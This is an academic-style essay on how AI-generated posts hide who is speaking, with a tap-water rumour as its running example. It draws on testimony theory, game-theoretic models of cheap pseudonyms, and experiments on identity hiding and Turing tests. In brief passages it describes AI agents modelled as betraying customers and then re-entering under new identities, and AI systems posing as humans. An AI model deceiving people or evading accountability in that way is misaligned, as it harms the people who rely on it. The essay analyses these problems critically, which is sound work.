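# Artificial speakers and source opacity: how AI-generated content affects the identification and accountability of sources

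## Testimony, and what listeners need to know about a speaker

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something in a way that invites them to believe it on the speaker's word. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does a friend who mentions that the bakery has closed. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers accept it as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when people learn from it. AI systems have made that argument a practical matter, because they now address statements to people, sometimes through accounts that look like anyone else's. Such a system is an artificial speaker, whether or not it counts as asserting anything. Its audience may face source opacity, meaning that they cannot find out what is speaking, who operates it, or whether several speakers have the same operator.

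Suppose that an account nobody recognises posts a short, confident warning on a town's message board that the tap water is unsafe, mentioning lead and advising parents to switch to bottled water. A resident who reads it cannot taste lead and has no laboratory to test for it. The author might be an engineer at the treatment works, a parent who misread a test strip, someone with bottled water to sell, or an AI system set up to post about water in forty towns. The wording could be identical in every case. What does the resident need to know about the account before believing it?

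### Speaking, and answering for what one says

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* examines an influential view that a person who asserts something also commits to its truth. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) illustrates what this commitment does with the example of a woman who has a seashell in her pocket. If she takes it out, onlookers have a reason to believe she has a shell that doesn't depend on her honesty. If she only says she has one, they have just her word, and she expects her visible commitment to persuade them. The tap-water post is like the second case, because it tells readers something without showing it. Adding a photograph of a laboratory report would bring it closer to showing, although believing a stranger's photograph also takes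 a good deal of trust.

Testimony and assertion overlap, but Goldberg (2010) argues in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech* that some testimony involves no assertion. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) quotes a definition from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or the audience reasonably takes it to do so. The second condition would cover the tap-water post whatever its author intended. But Lackey also holds that only persons can testify, which matters when the author may be a machine.

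The source of a statement is whoever or whatever it comes from, and an artificial speaker's statement can come from several parties. The AI system produces the words. The operator is the person or organisation that set the system to speak and could stop it. The developer built the underlying model, and is often a different organisation that knows nothing about the place where the system is used.

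Identification means knowing enough about who produced a statement to pick that speaker out again. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, calls a speaker anonymous when nobody in the audience is in a position to gain such knowledge, the speaker can reasonably expect this to continue, and the reason is that the speaker's identity is hidden. Under the last condition, an author is not anonymous just because readers never look at the cover. A writer whose pseudonym only she can connect to herself is still anonymous on this definition, so the tap-water account might carry a full name and a friendly photograph without identifying anyone.

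A speaker is accountable when others can identify them, and can also ask them for reasons and make them face consequences if the statement is false. Asking for reasons is a familiar part of conversation. Goldberg observes that it is odd for a speaker who is asked "how do you know?" to shrug and carry on.

Whether listeners can identify, question and punish a speaker is a separate matter from whether the speaker is reliable. A good thermometer is reliable, but nobody can ask it for reasons or punish it for a wrong reading. People treat computers the same way. Goldberg, quoted by Freiman, notes that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. A known liar's neighbours, by contrast, know where he lives and can demand his evidence or shun him, but they have little reason to believe what he says.

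The resident ultimately cares about reliability, since an accountable speaker can still be wrong about lead. Accountability matters because it is often the best evidence of reliability a stranger can offer. Few readers of the *New York Times* know the reporter whose article they are reading. Goldberg suggests that they still take her to be reliable because they are at least dimly aware that the paper edits its reporters to protect its reputation.

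### Three accounts of why testimony justifies belief

Philosophers disagree about what gives a listener justification for believing what someone says, and so they would give the resident different advice.

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that the listener needs evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the listener must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. If the listener also has a reason to think the statement false or probably false (a "defeater"), something else must cancel it.

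Global reductionists look for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Critics such as C. A. J. Coady reply that nobody could check enough reports to establish this, and that most attempts to check rely on further testimony. Local reductionists require evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion. This avoids the circularity, but seems to deny justified belief to a three-year-old who listens to a parent, or to a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel. Some local reductionists answer that the traveller can draw on the context despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by.

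The local version requires the resident to have evidence about the account, such as earlier posts that proved right or some sign that the author has seen test results. The global version requires less evidence about the account and more about speakers in general. It assumes that most people tend to say true things, which the resident learned from experience with human speakers. If artificial speakers write a growing share of what the resident reads, that experience supports trusting them only to the extent that they behave like those human speakers.

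Non-reductionists reverse this burden. They think listeners have a default right to believe what others tell them, and lose it only when they have a defeater. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind the view, held that humans are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they are told. Opponents object that the view, in its simple form, would let the resident believe the post at once. Elizabeth Fricker's counterexample is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In Lackey's, aliens drop a notebook that appears to be written in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook and none to believe it.

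The notebook is arguably the closer parallel to an artificial speaker. Reid bases default trust on a claim about what human beings are like, which does not obviously extend to other kinds of writers. Some non-reductionists also require listeners to be alert enough that they would have noticed a defeater if there had been one. On this view, the resident needs no positive evidence about the account, but does need some ability to notice if something were wrong with it.

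The assurance view starts from the relation between speaker and listener. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes on part of the responsibility for the resulting belief. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. An assurance counts only because someone meant to give it, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it. If someone else then challenges the listener, the listener can refer them to the speaker.

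Lackey objects to the assurance view with the case of an eavesdropper who overhears a remark meant for someone else. The eavesdropper has the same background knowledge as the intended listener and is just as good at judging testimony, so her belief seems equally well founded, although nobody assured her of anything. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that assurance adds justification, but there is still a practical difference, because the intended listener can go back to the speaker. On the assurance view, the resident needs to know that somebody able to take responsibility has taken it, and that the invitation to trust extends to readers of the message board.

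These theories differ less when the speaker is unknown. Goldberg argues that, whatever an assertion entitles a listener to assume, hearing it is never enough by itself to justify believing it. The listener also needs information about the speaker, the act of speaking, the content or the context. A stranger on the street supplies some of this by looking at ease and sounding sure about something passers-by usually know about. An anonymous text supplies much less. Goldberg imagines someone who lands on a website about an unfamiliar place, where the prose is coherent and nothing clashes with common sense, and asks how confident the reader could be of noticing if the author had made it all up. The resident knows the town, but is in much the same position on the question of lead in the pipes.

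Goldberg concludes that someone who hears a claim face to face can have warrant to accept it, while an equally knowledgeable and skilled person who reads the same claim by the same author, without knowing who wrote it, does not. On this account, the rules of assertion stay the same when the speaker is anonymous, and only the expectations drop. *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* goes further, arguing that the norms for known speakers should not apply to anonymous ones at all.

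Goldberg was writing about anonymous humans, so much of the resident's problem predates artificial speakers, as do some of the ways around it. A newspaper could check the engineer's story and publish it without the engineer's name, and readers could then hold the newspaper responsible. Wikipedia instead lets anyone correct an anonymous contribution with little effort.

### Epistemic vigilance

How people decide whom to believe is a separate question from how they should decide. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed, which they call epistemic vigilance. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone keeps a low-level, mostly unconscious watch on where the others are going.

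The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had reported evidence that people are more gullible than this. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had believed the sentences before checking them. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. A warning about drinking water is surely more like the statement about Patrick. The resident has every motive to check it, but has difficulty finding something to check it against.

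Some checks concern whether the source is competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it with this audience. The parent with the misread test strip lacks competence, and the bottled-water seller may lack benevolence. People form these impressions very quickly. When Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This correlation does not measure their accuracy. Sperber and colleagues review research on lie detection, which finds that people are poor at spotting lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old.

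Critics have used results like these to argue that vigilance cannot have much effect. The results look less damaging if vigilance relies mainly on a speaker's record and interests. Children seem to use such information early, since three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) replies that speakers are honest largely because their audience is vigilant, so vigilance has some of its effect before anyone speaks. Either way, a speaker's record helps only listeners who can tell that they are hearing the same speaker again.

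Listeners also check a statement's content. Understanding the statement brings related beliefs to mind, which can reveal a contradiction. The resident believes that the water company tests the supply, but the post implies that the tests failed or that somebody hid the results. The resident could dismiss the claim if the source were known to be unreliable, and would give up the weaker background belief if the source were authoritative. Because the account is unknown, the resident has no settled estimate of its reliability to weigh against the belief.

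Sperber and colleagues point out that agreement adds support to a claim only when people reached it independently. They suggest that people notice a lack of independence when it is obvious, as it often is face to face, but tend to miss it in information that circulates through a whole population. Twenty accounts reporting bad water may therefore look like strong evidence even if one operator runs them all.

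When readers have nothing else to go on, they can still consider the manner of a statement, which carries some information when the speaker is human. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, explains that a fluent, confident human speaker risks their reputation on a claim, has interests that others can weigh, and loses credibility over time if the confidence proves misplaced. Listeners could therefore treat confidence as a rough sign of knowledge, and stop trusting speakers whose errors showed that their confidence was unearned. Training a model towards what readers prefer breaks this connection, because the model produces fluent, confident text whether or not the content is right, and nobody's reputation depends on the particular claim.

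References alone do not restore the connection, because an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding in the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. Readers also imagine an author where there is none, based on the text's tone and vocabulary. The resident may picture a worried engineer and trust the text on that basis.

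Kubsch's argument is theoretical and concerns people who knowingly consult a chatbot, especially school students. Kubsch acknowledges that vigilance has not yet been tested as a measured disposition, especially where the AI is confidently wrong. Unlike those users, the resident who reads the tap-water post may not know that there is a machine to be wary of, which makes vigilance harder. But an AI system that posts about a town's water has an operator, who has interests and perhaps a reputation, and who could in principle answer for the claim if anyone could identify them. The question is which of the usual reasons for believing a stranger fail when the stranger may be artificial, and which of them people can restore.

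## How reputation keeps speakers honest

Suppose the tap-water post was false and came from the person selling bottled water. Whether the lie benefits the seller depends partly on what the town does after finding out. If readers stop believing the account, the seller suffers a reputational sanction, the loss of credibility or cooperation that follows discovered dishonesty. Sperber's claim that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant relies on such sanctions. But the sanction prevents the lie only if the seller expects it before posting and cannot easily escape it afterwards.

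A toy calculation, made up for illustration, shows how much depends on the way out. Let the lie bring the seller a gain g. With probability p, someone discovers the lie and traces it to the name that told it. The seller can then keep the name and lose future credibility worth L, or abandon the name and pay c to replace it. A calculating liar picks whichever is cheaper, so honesty pays only when

p × min(L, c) ≥ g.

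Suppose a seller gains g = 10 from a lie, has a p = 0.5 chance of being discovered, and loses L = 100 if that happens. If the seller cannot replace the name, the expected cost of lying is 0.5 × 100 = 50, five times the gain. If a replacement account costs 2, the expected cost falls to 0.5 × 2 = 1, and lying is profitable. With the same gain and chance of discovery, replacing the name would have to cost at least 20 to keep the seller honest.

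The replacement cost has to include everything it takes to be believed again. Opening an account may be free, but if the town ignored every account less than a year old, the seller would also go a year without being believed, and c would be much higher. So a community can protect itself by distrusting newcomers, though this hurts the honest ones.

### Support groups and cheap pseudonyms

A cheap pseudonym is a name or account that its holder can easily drop and replace. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a case from online health groups, where much of what people exchange is testimony. A woman told an eating-disorder group that she was ill and had an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. After they banished her too, she joined another group, where at last report she said she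 was dying of AIDS. She could easily start over because each new group knew nothing about her.

The other case involved a support group of about 400 people whose babies had been critically ill. For months they corresponded with someone who said she was a 15-year-old girl and turned out to be deceiving them. Many parents then stopped posting, and the group agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some honest newcomers.

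### Why fixed names work

Friedman and Resnick use a game to find out how much cooperation such a community can sustain. In every period, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets -1. For a speaker, defecting would roughly correspond to exploiting a listener's trust. At the end of each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so a player can expect to stay for 1/α periods. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

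If players cannot change their names, a simple rule can keep them all cooperating. Each player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous period, and defects against anyone who broke it. An offender regains a clean record by accepting this punishment and cooperating while the other player defects.

A player who defects once gets 2 now. With probability 1 - α the player is still there in the next period, and gets -1 as punishment, which makes an expected total of 2 - (1 - α). A player who cooperates gets 1 now and, with the same probability, another 1 in the next period, which makes 1 + (1 - α). After that the two situations are the same. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

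1 + (1 - α) ≥ 2 - (1 - α),

which simplifies to α ≤ 1/2. In other words, defecting gains 1 today and costs 2 tomorrow, so it does not pay if the player has at least an even chance of still being there tomorrow. When a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), cooperating brings 1.9 over the two periods and defecting brings 1.1.

This arrangement also tolerates accidents, such as when someone loses their internet connection in the middle of an online game and looks like a bad sport. Friedman and Resnick show that if players do the opposite of what they intended with a small probability ε, the average payoff per period is still at least 1 - 2ε, compared with 1 under perfect cooperation.

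### Free names and the newcomer penalty

The rule fails if players can change their names for free. A player can defect, collect 2, and return under a new name to receive the cooperation that everyone extends to newcomers. With α = 0.1, a player who does this once and then behaves well gets 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 over two periods, instead of 1.9. A player who defects and renames in every period can expect about 20 over a ten-period stay, compared with 10 for an honest player in the same community. Since everyone has the same incentive to defect, cooperation would not last.

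An alternative called a "grim trigger" works in theory even when players can freely change names. All players cooperate until anyone defects, and then everyone defects forever. A defector can't escape the punishment by taking a new name because it falls on the whole community. A player who defects gets 2 and then nothing, while one who cooperates can expect 1/α in total, so cooperation again holds for α up to 1/2.

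Few people would want to live under this rule, and a single mistake ends cooperation. In a community of 1,000 players who each make a mistake one time in a hundred, about ten will defect by accident in the first period. One malicious player could also end cooperation deliberately. Players could instead punish for a limited time and then forgive, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so new punishments would keep starting.

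A sturdier solution is to let established players take advantage of newcomers. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again, which removes the gain from cheating. Established players only need to defect often enough to cancel that gain. With α = 0.1 and very few mistakes, the formula in the paper implies that they defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers.

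Paying dues lowers the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 - α/(2 - α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. Higher turnover means more newcomers to mistreat, so the average is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each period and about 0.86 when a quarter do. The main theorem is that for α below 0.3, in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) has an average payoff noticeably higher than this.

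The proof shows that established players must, on average, do sufficiently better than newcomers, or somebody would cheat and start again as a newcomer. It also shows that the least wasteful way to create this gap is to let established players take from newcomers. The newcomer then gets 2 less than under mutual cooperation and the established player gets 1 more, so the pair loses only 1, whereas it would lose 2 if both defected. Schemes that look gentler, in which newcomers start with low stakes and build trust slowly, are less efficient for the same reason.

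Honest newcomers are punished along with returning cheats because the community cannot tell them apart, and any leniency toward newcomers would also help the cheats. If the community could punish only the returning cheats, it would lose almost nothing. Honest players who stay long enough to become established recover part of what they lost as newcomers, because they can then collect from later arrivals, but those who leave early do not.

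New speakers are likely to be disbelieved until they build a record. An engineer at the water treatment works who opens an account just to post one true warning about lead has no record, and will never gain the advantage that established speakers have over later newcomers. The town is also harmed if it ignores the warning.

A community could instead charge for names openly. An entry fee raises c without requiring anyone to mistreat others, but a given sum matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick imagine a population in which money matters a hundred times less to the wealthy than to the poor. With α = 0.1, a fee must be more than 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part, so the fee would keep the poor out. Friedman and Resnick prefer certificates that would limit each person to one lasting name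 per community without revealing whose it is.

In real markets, newcomers do have to accept worse terms until they build a reputation. Friedman and Resnick mention that when people trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation has to mail their card first and hope that the other one arrives. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the penalty directly. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under both his usual name and new names he had created, and buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name.

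### When dishonest players replace their names every time

Friedman and Resnick ask which arrangements can remain stable once everyone follows them, while Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask which kinds of players would spread through a population if successful strategies gained followers over time. The harmful players in their model are "whitewashers", who always defect and take a new identity after each interaction.

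Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, does well against many opponents when identities are permanent. Whitewashers, who keep changing identities, defeat it easily because it treats every encounter with them as the first. With Feldman and Chuang's standard payoffs, a whitewasher gets 5 in every round, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. Cooperating with strangers only some of the time doesn't solve the problem, but charging for identities helps. If there is a 90% chance of another round, whitewashing is no longer worthwhile once a new identity costs more than about 2.2, slightly more than the extra 2 that a defector gains in a round.

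Feldman and Chuang also consider players who share information about each other, as in gossip. These "discriminators" help anyone whose last recorded act was to help, and help strangers with some fixed probability. If half of the discriminators start with a good record, they can defeat the whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even that may not be enough. Longer games usually favour reputation because an ordinary cheat's record does them more harm over time, but here they favour the whitewashers, who never have a record.

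This caution greatly reduces payoffs. After the whitewashers have gone, the discriminators' average payoff is proportional to the probability of helping a stranger, so a population that helps strangers less than half the time gets less than half of what it could. The loss in Friedman and Resnick's game is only 5%. One reason for the difference is that the discriminators keep cruder records. A player who refuses to help a suspicious stranger gets a bad record, and others may then refuse to help that player. In Friedman and Resnick's game, everyone can see that the defection was justified, so distrust of newcomers does less damage when people can tell caution from dishonesty.

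### What people do when they can hide

These results are about calculating players, and real people may be more honest or more careless. Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, let 236 participants at the University of Michigan choose whether to be recognisable. They played in groups of four, and a computer randomly paired the members of each group in every period. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points and mutual defection 10. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5. After each period there was a 95% chance that the game would continue, so it lasted 20 periods on average. Each participant played five games, with different people each time.

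The experiment had seven treatments. In three of them, participants could not choose whether to show their identification numbers. Nobody saw the numbers in the first, partners saw them and could recall their own past dealings with that person in the second, and the whole group could see everyone's record in the third. In the other four treatments, participants chose in each period whether to show their number or hide it. Hiding was free in two of these and cost 2 points in the other two. Participants who hid their number left no record of what they did in that period.

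| Identification number | Who could see a player's record | Cooperation rate | Hiding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | Nobody | 33.4% | – |
| Always shown | Past partners | 61.6% | – |
| Always shown | Whole group | 76.0% | – |
| Free to hide | Past partners | 29.7% | 39.5% |
| Free to hide | Whole group | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| 2 points to hide | Past partners | 67.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 points to hide | Whole group | 72.9% | 2.9% |

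When only past partners could see a player's record, letting players hide their numbers reduced cooperation to about the level seen when nobody was recognisable. Players who hid in that treatment cooperated only 4.9% of the time, but even those who showed their numbers cooperated just 44.2% of the time. A group-wide record raised cooperation considerably, and participants who had one gradually learned to show themselves. By the last two games, they hid only a little more than 10% of the time.

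The effect of the 2-point fee is surprising because, as Kamei points out in *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, a later version of the paper, the fee was only 40% of the 5 points that a player gained by defecting against a cooperator. The toy calculation would predict that such a small fee makes little difference by itself. Partners were also less likely to cooperate with players who hid, which made hiding less profitable, but they also treated hidden players badly when hiding was free. Standard theory does not settle the matter, because both general cooperation and general defection are possible equilibria in all seven treatments. Kamei suggests that people may be especially tempted to hide when hiding is completely free. That is plausible for students in a laboratory, but a business that runs thousands of accounts would probably weigh the fee against the expected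 gain.

Hiding in this experiment was also easier to notice than renaming is in real life. A hidden player's partner knew that the player had chosen to hide, whereas an account with a new name may belong to a newcomer. In groups of four, hiding did not always conceal a player's identity. In the treatment with free hiding and a group-wide record, partners could have identified the hidden player in 276 of 710 cases.

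*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tests something closer to a real change of name. Buyers could send a seller up to 10 points, which the experimenter tripled, and the seller then decided how much to send back. The buyer rated the seller afterwards. In one version sellers kept their ratings for the whole experiment, and in another they could erase them and appear as new. Some real newcomers also joined during the experiment, so buyers could not tell them from sellers who had erased their ratings. A third version had no ratings at all.

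With permanent ratings, buyers invested 7.04 points on average and earned a return of 61%. When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers invested 6.00 and earned 36%. The drop in investment was only weakly significant, while the evidence for the drop in returns was somewhat stronger. Without ratings, buyers invested 5.16 and earned 16%, so erasable ratings still seem to have been better than none.

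The buyers distrusted new sellers, but not enough to remove the temptation to erase a bad record. A seller with one more negative rating than positive ones received 3.29 points on average, while a seller who appeared as new received 4.88, and 63% of erasures happened when sellers had exactly one more negative rating than positive ones. In the theoretical solution, buyers would have treated new sellers as badly as the worst known ones, and nobody would have renamed. Wibral's buyers treated new sellers better than that, so cheats still profited from renaming, even though honest newcomers faced some distrust.

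Some sellers also seem to have built up a good reputation in order to exploit it. Those who kept an identity for several rounds tended to treat buyers well at first and badly in the last round before they erased it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this temptation among AI agents that sell services. An agent can earn fees honestly, or steal part of what its customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. A better reputation brings more business, which gives the agent a reason to protect it but also more to steal. If an agent could take half of everything it handles, its gain from a single betrayal would rise from 50 to 500 as the amount it handles grew from 100 to 1,000.

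In terms of the toy calculation, g rises along with L. If c stays low, a long and honest record may be a poor guide to the next transaction. The same could be true of an account that posts accurate local news for two years, because its operator has reason to keep it credible only until a lie is worth more than the account.

### Lies that reputation does not reach

All of this assumes that people find out about the lies. Friedman and Resnick give their players a complete public history and set aside whether real reports are reliable. Feldman and Chuang leave untraceable defections for future work. In the toy calculation, the seller gains 10 by lying but loses an irreplaceable name worth 100 if caught, so honesty is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is at least 10%. At 5%, the expected loss from lying is 5, which is less than the gain.

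Much of the dishonesty in online markets goes unrecorded, even though buyers can see whether their parcel arrived. Wibral cites research suggesting that eBay users held back negative ratings for fear of retaliation, and that up to 21% of buyers may have been mildly or very dissatisfied. Reputation records may also be open to tampering. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that pushing an AI agent's score past a trust threshold in a public registry cost a median of between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. A false claim about lead in the water is harder to detect than a missing parcel, because a family that switches to bottled water unnecessarily stays healthy and may credit the account that warned them.

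Discovery does not guarantee punishment either. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2003), an earlier version of the eBay study, reports that one or two negative ratings did not lower the prices that new sellers received. Those buyers had no wish to be cheated, whereas readers sometimes enjoy a falsehood, particularly one that confirms what they already think of the water company. If official tests clear the water, some readers may conclude that the company is hiding something and trust the account more. The loss L is then negative, and a more permanent name would only help the liar benefit from the added trust.

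The games are also simpler than conversation. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that health forums are not pure prisoner's dilemmas, but defend the game as a way to make the incentives stark. Their players know at once whether the other side defected, though not whether it was deliberate. Listeners often have to wait to find out that a speaker was wrong, and then decide whether the speaker lied or misread a test strip. If they punish every error as a lie, careful people may say nothing. A player also cheats one partner at a time, while a single post can mislead a whole town, which raises the gain from lying without making the account any harder to replace.

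Reputation also does little to deter a speaker who has no further use for it. Someone with one warehouse of bottled water to sell, for example, may need the town's trust for only a week. Friedman and Resnick assume that players never know in advance when they will leave, because a player who knew would have nothing to lose by defecting in the last period.

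## What an artificial speaker can hide about its source

So far, the bottled-water seller has personally written every post. If an AI system writes them instead, the town may be unable to learn several things about the account. Each gap lowers p (the chance that someone traces a lie to the name it was posted under), c (the cost of a new name that readers will believe), or both.

### What readers may be unable to find out

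Readers who do not know that a machine runs an account will tend to overestimate the effort that went into building it. Two years of remarks about road closures and school plays look like the work of a resident, but an AI system can produce such histories for forty towns at once. If readers knew that a machine wrote the history, they would give it little weight, and a replacement account would have to earn their belief in a way that took more effort. Hiding the machine therefore lowers c. It also lowers p when a claim rests on the speaker's own life. Someone who knows that a machine runs the account can immediately dismiss "my daughter's blood test came back high", while someone who pictures a worried parent is unlikely to ask to see the results.

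Hiding the operator also lowers c. Readers can still catch the account in a lie, so p, which concerns the account's name, need not change. But the seller loses only the account, and keeps the shop and the reputation that would have suffered if anyone had connected them to it. A court would also find it harder to fine the seller, because it would first have to identify the person behind the username.

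Even a known operator may be working for someone else. A marketing agency could openly run a page about healthy homes without mentioning that a bottled-water company pays for it. People check a claim more carefully when they know who profits from it, so hiding the client lowers p. The agency's c stays about the same, but the client can hire a different agency next time.

It can also be unclear how much of a post a human wrote or checked. When the claim turns out to be false, the operator can blame the software, and readers cannot tell a deliberate lie from a machine's mistake. They discover the error but not the dishonesty, which lowers p and leaves c roughly unchanged.

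Both numbers fall when readers cannot tell that several accounts have the same operator. The apparent agreement makes checking seem unnecessary, and an operator who loses one account has others with established histories. Operators can do this without AI. Harris (2023), in *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, reports that Facebook groups set up by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran hundreds of invented American personas, organised two competing protests at the same Islamic centre in Houston.

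### Anonymity, pseudonyms and ghostwriters

Source opacity is separate from the better-known problem that even developers cannot fully explain why an AI model produces a given output from a given input. If the tap-water account ran on a model whose every parameter was public, researchers could study the model for years and the town would still not know who had set up the account. A bank's customers know who runs its chatbot, even though the model may be just as hard to explain.

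An anonymous letter hides who wrote it, but until recently its readers could assume that a person had written it and that one person could write only so many letters. A pseudonym also hides the writer, but it links one statement to the next, so it can carry a reputation if the writer keeps using it. Disposable pseudonyms, like those in Friedman and Resnick's game, cannot carry a reputation.

Harris uses the term "fake person" for a troll or bot that operates under a fabricated human identity and presents it as real. Someone who posts as "TapWatcher" without pretending this is a real name is not a fake person, even if their identity is well hidden. An impersonator goes further by using the identity of someone who exists. The impersonator exploits that person's reputation, and readers who discover the lie may punish the person impersonated.

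Ghostwriting hides who wrote the words, but it is still clear who is accountable for them. A mayor who reads out a speech by an aide is as accountable for it as if she had written it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a resident drafts a letter to the local paper and asks an AI system to improve the wording. The system may have chosen half the words, but the resident still signs the letter, so neither p nor c changes much. Readers do lose a clue, because polished wording no longer shows how carefully the resident thinks. The case is harder if the system also added a figure for the lead level that the resident never checked. Readers couldn't tell this from the letter, but they would know whom to ask.

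Machine translation can similarly attribute claims to people who never made them. If a resident writes in Vietnamese that the water may contain lead, and the software produces "the water contains lead", the town will hold her to the stronger claim. A note that software translated the post, with a link to the original, would solve most of this problem, because a reader who doubts the claim could check whether the error came from the author or the translation.

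A politician's authorised voice clone is a more awkward case. Suppose a mayor lets her office make telephone announcements in a synthetic copy of her voice. Listeners know whose reputation is at stake, but not whether she has heard the announcement herself. They may not even know that her office made it, because an impostor's clone could sound identical and nothing in the audio shows that she gave permission. If an approved announcement proves embarrassing, she can also blame an impostor, which lowers p.

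Some accounts are partly automatic and partly under a person's control. Harris notes that some owners of these "cyborg" accounts take responsibility for everything that appears, while others use the automation to extend the reach of an invented person. Only the second kind of account is a fake person. This difference seems to matter much more than the proportion of automatic posts, since a resident who takes responsibility for a feed that is 95% automatic is a more accountable source than a troll who writes every post by hand.

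A company chatbot that speaks under the company's name is almost the reverse of the tap-water account. A machine produces every word, and everyone knows who operates it. Customers may not know which developer built the model, but the company has a reputation that matters more to it than any single answer. Harris sees little harm in clearly labelled commercial bots but warns that unlabelled ones could cause many of the same problems as fake persons.

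Source opacity is better defined by what the audience can find out about whoever is behind the words than by whether AI produced them. A definition based on AI use would group this chatbot and the polished letter with the tap-water account, and would leave out the Internet Research Agency's human typists.

### Whether people can tell

Source opacity would be less of a problem if people could recognise a machine by talking to it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of how well a machine can pass for a person, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then decides which is human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in 2025 that gave American participants five minutes to talk to both. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, judges chose it over the real person in 73% of games. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than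 Real Humans* describes this as the first finding that models pass as human as often as actual humans do in Turing's set-up.

The models in that research passed only with elaborate instructions from the researchers, and only in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal language. In May 2026 they had 36 participants each ask their own questions of another participant and of ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own instructions. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook ChatGPT for the human, and 3 were undecided.

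Judges in the Finnish study often treated slang and careless grammar as signs of a human, and they were wrong more often than right when they relied on language. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, and perhaps when they probed the known weaknesses of language models. The study included only 36 games, too few to rule out that people have a modest ability to tell a model from a human.

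People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where humans and AI agents mixed in timed group chats and then guessed who was human. The agents wrote much longer messages than the people, which may have made them easier to identify. Segersven and Henttonen had told their model to write about as many words as the human did, and a careful operator could do the same.

Imitating one particular person should be harder than imitating people in general. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of a co-author's messages and had 20 of that author's friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together. The participants picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing, but the sample is so small that their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The researchers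 also gave participants a set topic to prevent questions such as what one friend gave another for a birthday, which a suspicious friend would probably ask first. They cite another study, based on a volunteer's private messages, in which current methods fooled strangers far better than acquaintances.

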